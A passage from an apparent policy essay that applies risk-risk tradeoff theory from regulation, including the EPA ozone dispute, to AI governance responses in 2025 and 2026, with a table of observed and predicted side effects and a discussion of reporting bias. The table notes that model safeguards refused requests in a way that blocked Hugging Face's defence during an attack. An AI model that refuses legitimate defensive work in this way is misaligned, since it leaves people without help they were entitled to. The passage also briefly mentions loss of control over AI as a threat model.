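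Graham and Wiener had considered this possibility and argued that such benefits would be rarer than harms, for political reasons. When a well-organised group asks the government to remove a risk, officials have little reason to care if the measure moves the risk to people who aren't taking part in the discussion. No similar force produces accidental benefits. If officials saw that a measure would help some other group, they would ask that group for political support in return, or trim the measure to avoid giving the benefit away for free.

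Rascoff and Revesz find several faults in this argument. It applies only when the harm falls on people other than those the rule protects, which leaves out two of Graham and Wiener's four types of tradeoff. Rules are also usually contested, so the people who might lose often have someone to represent them. When the EPA reconsidered chlorine in drinking water, for example, it negotiated with both industry and community leaders.

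An interest group also gains from proposing measures with wider benefits, because the people who benefit become allies. Officials often can't reduce these wider benefits even if they want to. For example, a limit on sulphur dioxide from power stations also cuts greenhouse gases, and it is hard to see how a regulator could prevent that.

These replies weaken the claim that benefits are rarer than harms, but they don't show that benefits are as common. Rascoff and Revesz also collected examples, and a list of good side effects is no more representative than a list of bad ones. Their stronger point is that nobody should assume which is more common before counting both.

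Graham and Wiener's concern about people without a voice may still apply to AI. The panel surveyed by Saeri and colleagues judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks. It gave the main responsibility for addressing those risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. So the people choosing the responses are not those most likely to suffer if a response goes wrong.

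A dispute over ozone shows that a feared side effect can turn out to be small when properly checked. Ozone at ground level damages the lungs, but it also blocks some ultraviolet light. When the EPA tightened its ozone limit in the 1990s, opponents argued that cleaner air would cause more skin cancer and cataracts. A federal appeals court ordered the agency to consider this, and in 2001 the agency concluded that the extra harm was negligible compared with the benefits.

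Lutter, whose studies the opponents had cited, and a co-author argued that the agency had given the evidence too little weight. But by then the disagreement was about the size of the predicted side effect, which was plausible but, by the agency's estimate, too small to matter.

### What AI responses did in 2025 and 2026

No AI response has had a check like the one on ozone. The table sorts what happened after several responses from what people only predict:

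| Response | Effect on the target risk so far | Side effect observed | Side effect only predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted access to Mythos and Astra | More disclosed software flaws after Mythos; the number of attacks prevented is unknown | Officials reportedly began to dictate who had access, which the White House disputes | Lasting advantage for approved companies |
| Refusals in public models | Public version of Astra refuses advanced hacking requests | Safeguards blocked Hugging Face's defence during an attack | Developers release stronger models because they trust the refusals |
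| Chip export controls | Chinese developers only months behind; they might have been closer without the controls | None clearly caused by the controls | More hostility, and Chinese chips that close the gap |
| Pauses and delays at OpenAI and Anthropic | More time for safeguards; no measured change in risk | Rivals kept releasing models; Google may have gained in coding | A careless developer takes the lead; progress jumps afterwards |
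| Anthropic's decision to drop its pause pledge | Anthropic level with OpenAI in September, perhaps for other reasons | A weaker public commitment to precautions | No developer pauses in a close race |
| Outside evaluators | METR expected Anthropic to revise a risk report after its review | Fear of discouraging invitations influenced the wording of METR and Redwood Research's report | False confidence in a small number of checks |
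| Incident reporting | Several incidents became public, some of them months late | None established | Vaguer records and a burden on smaller companies |
| White House Accord and Super Intelligence Force | None measured | None established | Political favouritism and concentrated power |
| Proposal for companies to slow down together | No joint slowdown | A lawsuit that might discourage talks about safety | A cartel |

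Nobody has measured how much any of these responses changes the chance of a catastrophe. The second column mostly lists things that might lower a risk, such as more disclosures or more time. The observed side effects are also much smaller than the predicted ones. Hugging Face lost time during an attack and then contained it with another model, which is far less serious than a permanent loss of control over AI.

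The worst side effects haven't happened yet, but that is only weak evidence that they won't. Suppose central control added 2 percentage points to the risk of tyranny over ten years, spread evenly. The chance of avoiding tyranny in any one year would fall by only about 0.2 points, so a calm 2026 is almost exactly what both supporters and critics of these measures would have expected.

### Why the visible cases mislead

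The table makes safeguards look worse than they are because it includes only publicly reported events, and the harm safeguards do is much more likely to be reported than the harm they prevent. When a safeguard stops a company from defending itself, the company is angry and the press covers it, but when a safeguard stops an attack, the attacker may give up without anyone learning what was planned.

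Uneven reporting can make harmful side effects look more common than they are. Suppose that governments and companies adopt 100 measures. Ten have a harmful side effect, ten have a side benefit and eighty have neither. Journalists report eight of the harmful ones, two of the beneficial ones and eight of the rest. A reader then sees 18 measures, 8 of which (44%) had a harmful side effect, although the true figure is 10%.

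Slow harms are easier to miss. An agency that gradually gains power over AI companies, or a company whose customers can no longer do without it, may cause no incident for years. Officials can also keep abuses secret. Reported cases therefore probably overrepresent quick, embarrassing side effects and underrepresent the loss of checks on power. That loss is the more serious harm if AI becomes as capable as its developers expect.

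Many of the sources also have a commercial interest in the outcome, as they did in the dispute over open models. OpenAI and Anthropic, which disclosed several of their own failures in 2026, appear in five of the table's nine rows, either by name or through their models. A developer that held back a model or had an incident without disclosing it would not appear in the table.

Even a fair sample would not show what would have happened without each response. Nine responses over two years, most of them affecting the same few companies, give almost no basis for estimating that.

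The New York hospital study avoided the reporting problem because researchers worked from the records of hospital stays instead of waiting for complaints. A comparable study of AI would list every safety measure that a group of governments and companies adopted in a given year. Researchers would write down the predicted harms and benefits of each measure at the start and later check what happened with all of them, including those that never made the news.
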